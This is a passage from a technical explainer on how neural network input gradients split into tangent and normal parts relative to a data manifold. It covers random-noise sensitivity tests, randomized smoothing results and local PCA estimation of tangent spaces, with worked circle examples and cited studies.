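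If the data cover the circle evenly, Q is half the identity matrix and the average normal part of the gradient of 4x₁ + 3x₂ is (2, 1.5). Adding c(|x|² − 1)/2 with a constant c doesn't change this average, because it adds cx to the gradient at each point and these vectors cancel around the circle. Removing the normal part at every point, as above, makes the average zero.

Quantities read from the full Jacobian can therefore change while the network's outputs on the data stay the same.

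### What determines the normal part

Outputs on the manifold don't determine the normal part, so it must depend on the network's architecture, its initialization, regularization, or noise in the data.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) looks for several models that solve a task in different ways by requiring their input gradients to be perpendicular. The paper describes a problem with this requirement: if the models meet it by differing only in the normal parts of their gradients, they still make the same predictions on natural data. In the circle example, choosing c = −6.25 gives the gradient (−2.25, 3) at (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the original (4, 3), although the two functions agree on the whole circle. To avoid this, the method also penalises the distance between each gradient and its projection onto a learned approximation of the manifold.

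The theorems cover all smooth functions, but a network's architecture limits which of them it can compute. For example, no other linear function matches 4x₁ + 3x₂ on the circle, so a linear model that fits these values must have a normal derivative of 4 at (1, 0). A model that first divides each input by its length must have a normal derivative of 0. Mackey and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem does not make the normal part of a trained network arbitrary, and they find that the normal part carries useful information in language models.

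*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) shows that in linear regression on data from a flat subspace, gradient descent leaves the normal derivative at its initial value. It also shows that in ReLU networks trained on such data, the normal derivative is sensitive to the initial values of parameters that training cannot change.

How much a practical network retains of its initialization depends on how it is trained. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the scale of the initial weights in image classifiers. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels. The range shrank to 4.3 percentage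 points with the Adam optimizer, and to zero with a well-tuned recipe that included weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. This suggests that standard training erases much of the effect of the initial scale. However, the experiments didn't measure normal derivatives, so the normal part could retain effects of initialization that don't show up in accuracy on natural images.

Some regularization methods add a penalty λ‖g‖² on the input gradient g, which splits into a tangent term λ‖Pg‖² and a normal term λ‖(I − P)g‖². Srinivas and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that the normal term should be much easier to reduce in training, because only shrinking the tangent term conflicts with fitting the labels. Their argument assumes that the network can change the two parts of the gradient independently. A linear function on the circle cannot do this, because reducing the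 normal part of its gradient changes its outputs on the data.

A large normal part can also arise without any deliberate choice. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, construct a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The class of a point is the sign of its first coordinate, and no data lie in a thin strip where that coordinate is close to zero. An infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin makes no test errors, and its gradient at every data point is parallel to the first axis. The gradient is therefore tangent to the curve for about half the data and normal to it for the other half. They prove that such a curve exists in every dimension above 1, so perfect accuracy on new data does not imply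 a small normal part.

### Noise and the ideal classifier

So far we have assumed that the data lie exactly on a manifold. Noise moves real data slightly off it, so the network's outputs there also affect its accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues use noise to define an ideal classifier off the manifold and to work out the normal part of its input sensitivity.

The best possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, computes the true probability of each class given the input. If all classes are equally common and class i has density p(x | i), this probability is

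p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j).

If the data lie exactly on a manifold, the densities are all zero away from it, and the formula gives 0/0. Adding noise to the data makes the densities positive everywhere, so the classifier has a definite gradient at every input:

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j).

Because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, any term that the gradients of all the class densities share cancels.

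Srinivas and colleagues apply this cancellation to image backgrounds. They divide each image into a signal and a distractor, the largest set of pixels whose distribution does not depend on the class. In pictures of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The distractor contributes the same term for every class, so that term cancels from the ideal classifier's gradient. They conclude that this gradient lies along the "signal manifold", which describes only variation in the signal. Changing the background is a tangent step on the data manifold, but it does not change the ideal classifier's output.

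Some datasets have no distractor, so the signal manifold is the same as the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the whole digit helps to predict the class and the background is always blank. In a large and varied collection of photographs, the background can also help to predict the class.

Their proof assumes that the gradient of each class's log-density is tangent to the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues examine this assumption for a density that depends on the nearest point of the manifold and falls off with the distance r to that point. If the density falls off like exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level, the normal derivative of the log-density is −r/σ². This derivative is zero on the manifold, but near the manifold it can be much larger in magnitude than the tangent part. If all classes share one manifold and one noise level, the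 normal derivative is the same for every class and cancels, so the ideal classifier's gradient has no normal part, even at points slightly off the manifold.

The conclusion can fail if the classes lie on different manifolds. Suppose one class covers a circle of radius 1 evenly and another covers a circle of radius 1.2, both with σ = 0.1. At radius ρ, the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second has the radial derivative

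−(ρ − 1)/σ² + (ρ − 1.2)/σ² = −0.2/σ² = −20.

The ideal classifier's derivative around the circle is zero, so its gradient is entirely normal to the circle. This case may be common, since experiments by Brown and colleagues with a separate image generator for each class suggest that classes often lie on separate pieces of the data manifold.

Even when noise determines the ideal classifier, it may constrain a trained network only weakly. If σ = 0.01 in the circle example, an error of 4 in the normal derivative changes the output at a typical data point by about 0.04 and adds about 0.0016 to the mean squared error.

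With few data points, a little noise can produce a large normal derivative. He et al. show that in linear regression with n data points and noise of size σ, the fitted normal derivative is of order 1/(σ√n). By chance, the part of the labels that the linear model cannot explain has a correlation of order 1/√n with the noise, and the fit divides this by σ. Keeping the normal derivative bounded as σ shrinks therefore takes on the order of 1/σ² points, or about 10,000 for σ = 0.01. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones. Adding more noise would help, but it can reduce accuracy, and on a curved manifold it can move points with different labels to the same place.

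### How firmly the data fix the tangent part

The tangent parts are equal only if the two functions have equal outputs on the whole manifold, so equal accuracy is not enough. Suppose a classifier on the circle uses the sign of 4x₁ + 3x₂ to choose between two classes. Multiplying this function by exp(−0.75x₂), which is always positive, doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the tangent derivative at (1, 0) from 3 to 0.

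Matching the outputs at a finite set of data points isn't enough to fix the tangent derivative either. Take 100 points equally spaced by angle θ around the circle, starting at (1, 0). Adding −0.03 sin(100θ) to the function leaves its output unchanged at all 100 points and changes it by at most 0.03 elsewhere on the circle. But the tangent derivative falls by 3 at every data point, which reduces it to zero at (1, 0).

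Ruling out such rapid wiggles requires a smoothness assumption. Suppose the difference h between two functions is zero at data points a distance δ apart along the circle. Then the derivative of h along the circle must be zero somewhere between any two neighbouring points. If the second derivative along the circle never exceeds s in size, the first derivative at a data point is at most sδ in size. With 100 points, δ is about 0.063, so s = 10 limits the difference between the two tangent derivatives to about 0.63. More data points tighten this bound. No number of points exactly on the circle gives a similar bound for the normal derivative, even if h is just as smooth off the circle, because c(|x|² − 1)/2 is zero at all of them.

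The bound on the tangent part tightens much more slowly in higher dimensions. Halving the spacing between points on a k-dimensional manifold takes about 2ᵏ times as many points, or about a million times as many when k = 20. So for images, the tangent part also depends heavily on how smoothly the network behaves between data points.

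## Why random noise mostly tests normal directions

The simplest way to test a network's sensitivity is to add random noise to an input and record how much the output changes. This requires no knowledge of the manifold. But when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, nearly all of the noise lies in directions off the manifold, where the data do not determine how the network responds.

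### How much of a random vector is tangent

Let u be isotropic noise with independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance σ². The coordinates of u have the same distribution in any set of perpendicular axes, so we can choose axes whose first k directions span the tangent space. The tangent part Pu then consists of the first k coordinates, so its expected squared length is kσ², compared with dσ² for all of u. The expected share of the squared length in the tangent space is exactly k/d, because the d coordinates have equal expected shares that add up to 1.

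The share varies from one noise vector to the next. It equals Z/(Z + W), where Z is the sum of k squared standard normal variables and W is the sum of the other d − k. Such a ratio follows the Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. A paper in combinatorics, *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), contains a short proof. A physics dissertation, *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, gives the mean as k/d and the variance as

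2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2)).

For a 10-dimensional manifold of 32 × 32 pixel images, k = 10 and d = 1,024. The expected share is about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, and about 95% of noise vectors have a share between 0.3% and 2%. The length fraction, the square root of the share, is about 0.1, so a typical noise vector makes an angle of about 84° with the tangent space. For 256 × 256 pixel images with the same k, d is 65,536, so the length fraction is about 0.012 and the angle is more than 89°.

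When d is much larger than k, the share is close to zero, but its spread relative to its mean is about √(2/k), which hardly depends on d. This is because W is a sum of so many terms that it barely varies, while Z has only k terms. Large multiples of the mean are still very rare. By a bound used in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), the probability that the share exceeds β times its mean is at most exp(k(1 − β + ln β)/2). For k = 10 and β = 5, this is less than one in 150,000.

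### The chance baseline

The same distribution applies to a fixed vector and a randomly oriented tangent space, because only their relative orientation matters, so it gives a baseline for input gradients. Bordt and colleagues use √(k/d) as the length fraction to expect from a vector unrelated to the manifold. On their 32 × 32 pixel digits, gradients have a systematic relation to the manifold only if their average length fraction is well above 0.1. A single image is weak evidence, since about 3% of random vectors have a length fraction above 0.14. They also avoid image generators with very many latent dimensions, because the length fraction of any vector approaches 1 as k approaches d.

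The baseline assumes a vector with no preferred direction, which can make it too easy to exceed. Bordt and colleagues enlarged their digits to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, which lowered the baseline from 0.1 to 0.012. Interpolation is linear, so all the enlarged digits and their tangent vectors lie in a flat subspace of smooth images with at most 1,024 dimensions. A random vector from that subspace still has a length fraction of about 0.1. A gradient's length fraction could therefore be about eight times the baseline just because the gradient is smooth.

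### The response to noise

For small noise, the change in the output is approximately Ju. Its mean square is

E‖Ju‖² = tr(J E[uuᵀ] Jᵀ) = σ²‖J‖²,

since E[uuᵀ] = σ²I. The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is therefore the mean squared response to isotropic noise, divided by the noise variance. Splitting J gives

E‖Ju‖² = σ²‖JP‖² + σ²‖J(I − P)‖².

In the circle example, the tangent and normal derivatives at (1, 0) are 3 and 4. Noise with σ = 0.01 therefore gives a mean squared response of 0.0025, of which 0.0009 comes from the tangent direction and 0.0016 from the normal direction.

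The derivation uses only the noise's covariance, so the noise needs equal variance in every direction but doesn't need to be Gaussian. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies the same identity to vectors of random signs. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) instead scale the noise in each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, then estimate a level that the network's mean squared error stays below with 95% probability. On handwritten digits, this scaling adds no noise to a pixel that is blank in every image, so the tangent share of the noise is probably higher than k/d. For noise with a general covariance matrix S, the mean squared response is tr(JSJᵀ). The tangent and normal parts of such noise can be correlated, and then their separate mean squared responses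 don't add up to the total.

### Mostly normal noise, but not always a mostly normal response

Two claims about noise are easy to confuse. The first is that isotropic noise is almost entirely normal, which follows from k and d alone and holds for every network. The second is that the network's response to the noise is almost entirely normal, which also depends on the Jacobian. If T and N are the per-direction sensitivities in the tangent and normal spaces, the tangent part supplies the fraction

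kT² / (kT² + (d − k)N²)

of the mean squared response. This is the tangent energy fraction. It equals k/d when T = N, and it reaches one half when T²/N² = (d − k)/k. For k = 10 and d = 1,024, the squared sensitivity must be about 101 times larger along the manifold, which makes T about 10 times N. For d = 65,536, T must be about 81 times N.

| T divided by N | Tangent share of response, d = 1,024 | Tangent share of response, d = 65,536 |
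|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 90% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

A noise test therefore mostly measures normal sensitivity, unless the network is far more sensitive along the manifold than off it. The test alone can't show whether this is the case, because it gives only the sum of the tangent and normal terms.

Enlarging the images can reduce the tangent share of the noise without changing the tangent share of the response. Suppose we replace each pixel of a 32 × 32 image with an 8 × 8 block of equal pixels, and the network first averages each block and then works as before. The tangent share of the noise falls by a factor of 64, from 1% to 0.015%. But averaging removes most of the added noise and shrinks both terms of the response by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

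Trained networks often respond strongly to input changes in only a few directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) computes Jacobians from the input to the last hidden layer and reports that a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input values typically has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. Isotropic noise has at most about 0.5% of its expected squared length in that many directions, and the rest hardly affects the last hidden layer. Whether the response is tangent or normal depends on how those few directions lie relative to the manifold, which *Neural Expansion* does not measure. It does measure how far one can move from a training image before the predicted class changes. In a network for handwritten digits, this distance grew during training along random directions, but grew faster along the singular directions of the Jacobian, especially those with small singular values.

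### Sensitivity near the training data

The best-known large study of the Jacobian norm is *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018). They wanted to know why large networks often perform better on new data than small ones, even though large networks can represent more complicated functions. They trained fully connected networks on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their largest experiment used 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings, up to 65 layers deep and 65,536 units wide. Most of their comparisons include only networks that classified every training image correctly.

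Their main measure is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. They justify it with the noise identity above. For their second measure, they count the linear regions along a closed path by recording each time a hidden unit switches from one linear piece to another.

To compare the network's behaviour near the data and far from it, they trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and tracked both measures along three kinds of ellipse in the input space. The first was random and almost certainly passed nowhere near a real digit. The second passed through three training images of different classes, and the third through three training images of the same class. Between the training images, the points on these last two ellipses are weighted sums of the images. Such sums usually don't look like digits, though sums of images of the same digit come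 closer.

The Jacobian norm was roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the other two, it dropped sharply near each training image and was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The density of switches showed the same pattern.

Novak and colleagues compare locations they describe as on and off the data manifold, rather than directions. They computed the norm of the whole Jacobian at each point of an ellipse, which includes both tangent and normal directions. A low norm at a training image could come from a small tangent part, a small normal part or both. A point far from the data has no tangent space of its own, so the Jacobian can't be split there without using the tangent space at the nearest point of the manifold.

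Confidence may also explain part of the drop. Networks are usually nearly certain about images they have learned to classify, and this shrinks the Jacobian of the probabilities. Some misclassified test images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones, because the network was confident in the wrong class. The density of switches does not depend on confidence in this way, so its drop near the training images is better evidence that the function itself is simpler there.

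To compare networks, they counted switches between linear regions along a path closer to the manifold, a closed loop made by interpolating between 28 horizontal translations of an image. Sliding an image sideways is a tangent direction when the data include shifted copies, so this is the nearest the study comes to a directional test. However, the count measures how often the Jacobian changes along the path, not how much the output changes. A network could cross many regions while its output stays almost constant.

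### The link with generalization

Novak and colleagues found that a lower Jacobian norm correlated with a smaller generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on the training images and on the test images. Both fell when training used correct labels instead of random ones, shifted and flipped copies of the images, ReLU units instead of units that saturate, or small batches instead of the full dataset. The correlation also held on all four datasets when many settings varied at once. The number of switches was less useful for comparing networks of different sizes, because it depends strongly on the number of units.

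The correlation does not show which part of the Jacobian matters. In the largest experiment, the images were 24 × 24 pixels in three colours, so d = 1,728. If the manifold's dimension k were 20, the normal part would supply more than half of the squared norm unless the squared sensitivity per direction were at least 85 times larger along the manifold than off it. The networks could therefore differ mainly in their normal sensitivity.

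Normal sensitivity can affect accuracy directly only if noise moves the test images off the manifold. Alternatively, a common cause, such as smaller weights or greater confidence, could reduce both normal and tangent sensitivity, while only the tangent part affects the test outputs. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to split the norm and check which part predicts the gap. Because the study is correlational, they would also need to change one part while holding the other fixed. The experiments cover only fully connected networks, so they don't show whether the link holds for convolutional networks or transformers.

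### Random noise and worst-case noise

Image classifiers often tolerate random noise that is far longer than the shortest step that changes their answer. The geometry of random vectors explains much of this difference. For a linear classifier with two classes and input gradient g, the shortest step from an input to the decision boundary runs along g. If that step has length r, the distance to the boundary along a unit vector v is r‖g‖/|gᵀv|. For a random v in d dimensions, the mean square of gᵀv is ‖g‖²/d, so the distance is typically about √d times r.

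Fawzi and colleagues extend this result to the worst step within a random subspace. The projection of g onto a random q-dimensional subspace has, on average, q/d of g's squared length. The shortest step within the subspace that crosses the boundary is therefore about √(d/q) times r, which equals r when q = d. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, this step is only about 10 times as long as the worst step in the full space.

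For nonlinear classifiers, their theorem requires the decision boundary to be nearly flat on the relevant scale. They tested the formula on four image classifiers, two of them trained on ImageNet's large photographs, using 1,000 images for each. For q between d/100 and d, the average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The curvature condition becomes stricter as q falls, and their plots of the boundaries supported it only down to about d/1,000, not for a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) also derives a factor of √d for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and reports that the predictions match the behaviour of deep image classifiers under random noise.

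A tangent space isn't a random subspace, but the random case shows what to expect if the gradient g is unrelated to the manifold. For a linear classifier, the shortest tangent step that reaches the boundary has length r, the length of the worst step, divided by the fraction of g's length that lies in the tangent space. The tangent step is 10 times as long as the worst step when that fraction is at its chance value of 0.1, and only twice as long when it is 0.5. Fawzi and colleagues also tried a structured subspace, spanned by shifted and resized copies of three words, with d/q of about 228. They found an imperceptible pattern of words that changed a classifier's answer, so their formula can still be a useful guide for some subspaces that aren't random.

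### How noise level and dimension set the distance

The noise level σ is the typical change in one coordinate, while the whole noise vector has length about σ√d. With σ = 0.1, that length is 3.2 for d = 1,024 and 25.6 for d = 65,536. The tangent part has length about σ√k, which for k = 10 is 0.32 in both cases. Increasing d at fixed σ therefore adds normal noise without reducing the tangent noise. The tangent part shrinks as d grows only if we hold the total length fixed.

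With σ fixed, the movement along the manifold can still vary relative to the distances between images. If we enlarge images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, these distances grow about eightfold, because 64 times as many pixels contribute to each squared distance. The tangent noise keeps its length of 0.32, so relative to these distances it moves the image only about an eighth as far.

For a linear classifier with two classes, σ rather than the noise's total length determines how often noise changes the answer. The noise changes gᵀx by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖, so it moves the input across the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ equals r, the length of the shortest step that changes the answer, this probability is 16% in any dimension. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528, and the noise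 is then about 388 times longer than that step.

### Tangent and normal noise of equal length

We can separate the two responses experimentally by projecting the noise. If ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, then Pε is tangent to the manifold and (I − P)ε is normal to it. The same projection works in hidden layers, where *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) estimates Jacobians using noise confined to the manifold of activations.

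These two vectors have very different lengths, about √k and √(d − k). For k = 10 and d = 1,024, the normal vector is about 10 times longer, so a larger response to it may reflect only its length. To compare steps of length L, we rescale each draw:

u_T = L · Pε / ‖Pε‖, u_N = L · (I − P)ε / ‖(I − P)ε‖.

For small L, the mean squared responses are L²‖JP‖²/k and L²‖J(I − P)‖²/(d − k). Dividing them by L² and taking square roots gives the per-direction sensitivities. Without rescaling, the responses to the projected vectors measure the total sensitivities instead.

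A simpler method matches only the average squared length. It gives the tangent noise a standard deviation of L/√k per direction and the normal noise L/√(d − k), which are 0.316 and 0.031 in the example with L = 1. This works equally well in the linear range. For longer steps, rescaling each draw is safer, because the squared length otherwise varies from draw to draw by about 45% for tangent noise with k = 10 and about 4% for normal noise.

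Isotropic noise of the same length L can help test whether the steps are short enough for the Jacobian to describe the response. If they are, the mean squared response to the noise must equal k/d times the mean squared response to tangent steps plus (d − k)/d times that to normal steps. Halving L should also reduce all three mean squared responses to a quarter. If either check fails by more than sampling error, the steps are too long.

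### What matching changes in practice

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of length can matter in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They study randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority guarantees that a small enough step won't change the result. Their certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that get both the correct label and this guarantee.

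They applied this method to a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. For each of 100 test images, they found the 500 nearest neighbours and used local PCA to estimate the directions in which these neighbours vary. Their method adds manifold-shaped noise, which has more variance in the directions in which the neighbours vary more. They compared this with isotropic noise of standard deviation σ, isotropic noise shortened to the length of the manifold-shaped noise, and noise of that same length that lay within the PCA subspace and had equal variance in each of its directions.

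| σ | Isotropic | Isotropic, matched length | PCA subspace, matched length | Manifold-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At 45%, the classifier answers "no smile" to everything. Comparing the first and last columns at the same σ mixes the effects of direction and length, because the isotropic noise is more than six times longer. At σ = 0.5, shortening the isotropic noise accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points between the columns. At σ = 1, shortening it accounts for only 2 of the 41 points, and confining the noise to the PCA subspace accounts for another 35.

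Isotropic noise in 150,528 dimensions has only about 0.3% of its squared length in a 500-dimensional subspace, so the two middle columns come close to a comparison of normal and tangent noise. At equal length, steps outside the subspace disturbed this classifier more. This does not establish that its Jacobian is more sensitive per direction in normal directions. At σ = 1, the manifold-shaped noise varies as much as the neighbouring photographs do, which is far from a small step. Niazi and colleagues also trained the classifier without noise, and certified accuracy counts label changes instead of changes in the output. The subspace may also include normal directions, because 500 neighbours can span up to 499 dimensions even if the manifold has far fewer.

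Long tangent steps also have the problem that they leave a curved manifold. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) avoid this by replacing each tangent step with a geodesic of the same length, which goes straight ahead within the surface. They use noise for training instead of testing. They show that when a network already fits the training data, small isotropic noise adds a penalty proportional to ‖g‖², whereas tangent noise penalises only ‖Pg‖² and leaves the normal part of the gradient unpenalised.

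In experiments with small networks trained on curved surfaces in three dimensions, isotropic noise did not reduce the test error on a tightly rolled sheet, while tangent noise reduced it by 38% and geodesic noise by 53%. On the other surfaces, the differences were mostly within the experimental uncertainty. Each method used its own best noise level, so the noise lengths were not matched. On average, two-thirds of the squared length of isotropic noise near a surface in three dimensions is tangent to the surface, so most of the noise in these experiments was tangent even without projection.

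## Finding tangent spaces from neighbouring data points

For the circle and the moving letter L, we can calculate the tangent projection P from the formula that generates the data. Photographs have no such formula, so we have to estimate P from the photographs. The most direct approach uses a data point's nearest neighbours, because differences between nearby points on a manifold are approximately tangent to it.

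### Local PCA

The standard method is local PCA. To estimate the tangent space at a data point x:

1. Find the m nearest neighbours of x, or all the data points within a radius r.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean from each of them.
3. Form the covariance matrix of the centred neighbours.
4. Make the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues the columns of B, and set P = BBᵀ.

If the neighbours evenly fill a flat k-dimensional ball of radius r, the covariance matrix has k eigenvalues equal to r²/(k + 2), and the other d − k are zero. Curvature adds some variance in normal directions. On the unit circle, neighbours spread evenly over the angles from −a to a around (1, 0) have a variance of about a²/3 in the tangent direction and a⁴/45 in the normal direction. For a = 0.5, the variances are about 0.08 and 0.001, so the leading eigenvector is the tangent direction.

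This works because the neighbours lie symmetrically around the point. If the data stop at (1, 0) and all the neighbours have angles between 0 and 0.5 radians, the leading eigenvector is the tangent at the middle of that arc, which is tilted 0.25 radians (about 14°) from the tangent at (1, 0). Adding more neighbours on the same arc doesn't reduce the tilt.

For images, the d × d covariance matrix need not be formed, because its leading eigenvectors are also the leading left singular vectors of the d × m matrix whose columns are the centred neighbours. These columns span at most m − 1 dimensions, so m must be larger than k, and in practice it should be much larger.

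### How many directions to keep

When the tangent space's dimension k is unknown, the usual rule is to keep the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the neighbours' variance, such as 95%. In high dimensions, a little noise makes the estimate of k very sensitive to that share.

Suppose k = 10, d = 1,024, the neighbours fill a flat ball of radius r, and each coordinate has noise with standard deviation 0.01r. With unlimited neighbours, the rule gives the following answers.

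| Share of variance kept | Directions kept |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9 |
| 85% | 10 |
| 90% | 89 |
| 95% | 557 |
| 99% | 931 |

Each normal direction accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance, but the 1,014 of them together account for 11%, so any rule that keeps more than 89% of the variance has to include some of them. Each one included moves part of the network's normal response into the estimated tangent part.

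Looking for the largest drop between successive eigenvalues works better in this example, because the eleventh eigenvalue is more than 800 times smaller than the tenth. Real images may not show such a clear drop, because curvature produces eigenvalues of intermediate size and the data vary much less along some tangent directions than along others.

*Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2021) proves that the variance rule finds the correct k under certain conditions. One is that the discarded share of the variance is below 1/(2d), which is 0.05% for d = 1,024, so the guarantee doesn't cover common choices such as keeping 90% or 95%. Another is that the noise is very small compared with the neighbourhood, which excludes the noise in the table.

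### The trade-off between noise and curvature

The size of the neighbourhood matters as much as k. In a very small neighbourhood, the noise is as large as the differences between the points, so the leading directions are close to random. In a very large one, the manifold bends away from its tangent space. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (Kaslovsky and Meyer, 2014) derives an error bound that includes both effects.

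The error is the Frobenius norm of P̂ − P, where P̂ is the estimate of the projection P. The square of this norm is twice the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, which measure how far the two subspaces are tilted from each other. For k = 10, the norm can't exceed √20, or about 4.5.

Their model assumes that the neighbours evenly fill a ball of radius r when projected onto the tangent space, that the manifold curves quadratically, and that every coordinate has Gaussian noise with variance σ². The bound is simplest when all the principal curvatures equal κ, so that the manifold bends at the rate κ towards each normal direction. Writing c = κ√(k(d − k)) and leaving out factors that depend on the desired confidence, it becomes

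‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ (2√2/√m) · [c r³ + σ√(k(d − k)) · (σ + r/√(k + 2) + c r²/((k + 2)√(k + 4)))] / Δ,

where

Δ = r²/(k + 2) − c²r⁴/((k + 2)²(k + 4)) − σ²(√k + √(d − k)).

The denominator Δ measures how well the tangent directions stand out. Its first term is the variance of the neighbours in each tangent direction, its second is the variance that curvature creates in the normal space, and its third comes from noise. If Δ is zero or negative, a direction made of noise or curvature can take the place of a tangent direction, and the bound gives no information.

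The numerator contains chance correlations, which tilt the estimated tangent space. The term c r³ comes from correlations between the neighbours' tangent positions and their displacement by curvature. The three terms in the round brackets come from correlations of the noise with itself, with the tangent positions and with the curvature displacement. These correlations all shrink like 1/√m as the number of neighbours, m, grows.

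To see the trade-off, take k = 10, d = 1,024, σ = 0.01 and κ = 0.03. At r = 0.2, the noise term makes Δ negative. The bound is 225/√m at r = 0.25, falls to 91/√m at r = 0.5, and rises to 127/√m at r = 1 as curvature outweighs noise. Even at r = 0.5, bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 8,300 neighbours, though the actual error can be smaller than this upper bound. At a fixed data density, a larger radius also helps by including many more neighbours, because m grows like rᵏ.

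Kaslovsky and Meyer tested the bound on a three-dimensional manifold in 20 dimensions, using 1.25 million simulated points. The true error was large at both small and large radii, as the bound predicts, and the curves of the true error and the bound had nearly the same shape. In one test, the radius that minimised the bound differed from the best radius, but using it raised the error by only about 0.01.

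Using the bound to choose a radius requires k, the curvature and the noise level, which are usually unknown. In tests on a four-dimensional manifold, moderate errors in the noise level or in the smaller curvatures had little effect on the chosen radius. Errors in k mattered much more. When Kaslovsky and Meyer assumed values of k from 1 to 7, the chosen radius ranged from close to the best value to nearly the size of the whole manifold.

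The bound also measures r from a noise-free point, but x is noisy. To find that point, they average the data inside a ball around x and record how the average moves as the ball grows. They then fit a quadratic curve to this movement and extrapolate it to a radius of zero.

### When no neighbourhood works

If both noise and curvature are large, Δ is negative at every radius. To find the limit, let y = r²/(k + 2), so that

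Δ = y − c²y²/(k + 4) − σ²(√k + √(d − k)).

This quadratic in y is positive somewhere only if its discriminant is positive, which requires

c²σ² < (k + 4) / (4(√k + √(d − k))).

For k = 10 and d = 1,024, the right-hand side is 14/(4 × 35.0), or about 0.1. On the left, c² is 10 × 1,014 × κ². Dividing both sides by 10,140 and taking the square root gives κσ < 0.0031.

This limit is less strict than it looks, because κ is the curvature towards a single normal direction. A path along the manifold bends towards all 1,014 normal directions, so its total curvature is κ√1,014, or about 32κ. The limit therefore requires the path's radius of curvature to be at least about 10σ. For 256 × 256 pixel images with the same k, the minimum is about 27σ. Meeting the limit only ensures that some neighbourhood radius gives a positive Δ. An accurate estimate also requires enough neighbours within that radius.

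### How the error falls with more data

Even without noise, local PCA needs neighbours that are close enough for the manifold to look flat. How close depends on the manifold's reach τ, which is the distance from the manifold to the nearest point that has more than one closest point on the manifold. The unit circle has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Two parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of at most 0.1, even if both are flat, because a point halfway between them is equally close to both. Neighbourhoods must still be small in this case, because a large enough neighbourhood around a point on one sheet includes points from the other.

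A manifold with reach τ has curvature at most 1/τ. A neighbour at distance h from a point x lies at most h²/(2τ) from the tangent space at x, so the line from x to that neighbour makes an angle of at most about h/(2τ) with the tangent space. This suggests that a tangent space estimated from neighbours within radius h has an error of order h/τ.

The radius can't be too small, because each neighbourhood must contain enough points. A ball of radius h contains roughly nhᵏ of the n data points, up to a constant. Making this about log n ensures that, with high probability, no data point lacks neighbours, and it gives a radius of order (log n / n)^(1/k). Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021), in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*, prove that with this radius, the largest angle error at any data point is at most a constant times

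(log n / n)^(1/k) / τ.

The constant depends on k and on how unevenly the data cover the manifold, but not on d.

In Kaslovsky and Meyer's model, by contrast, the error at a fixed radius keeps shrinking as m grows, because the neighbourhoods are symmetric and the tilts caused by curvature average out. Aamari and colleagues allow the density to jump and the manifold to have an edge, so a neighbourhood can be lopsided, like the one at the end of the arc, and then only a smaller radius reduces the tilt.

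If we ignore the logarithm, halving this bound takes 2ᵏ times as much data, just as halving the spacing between points does. That means 4 times as much data for k = 2 and about 1,000 times as much for k = 10.

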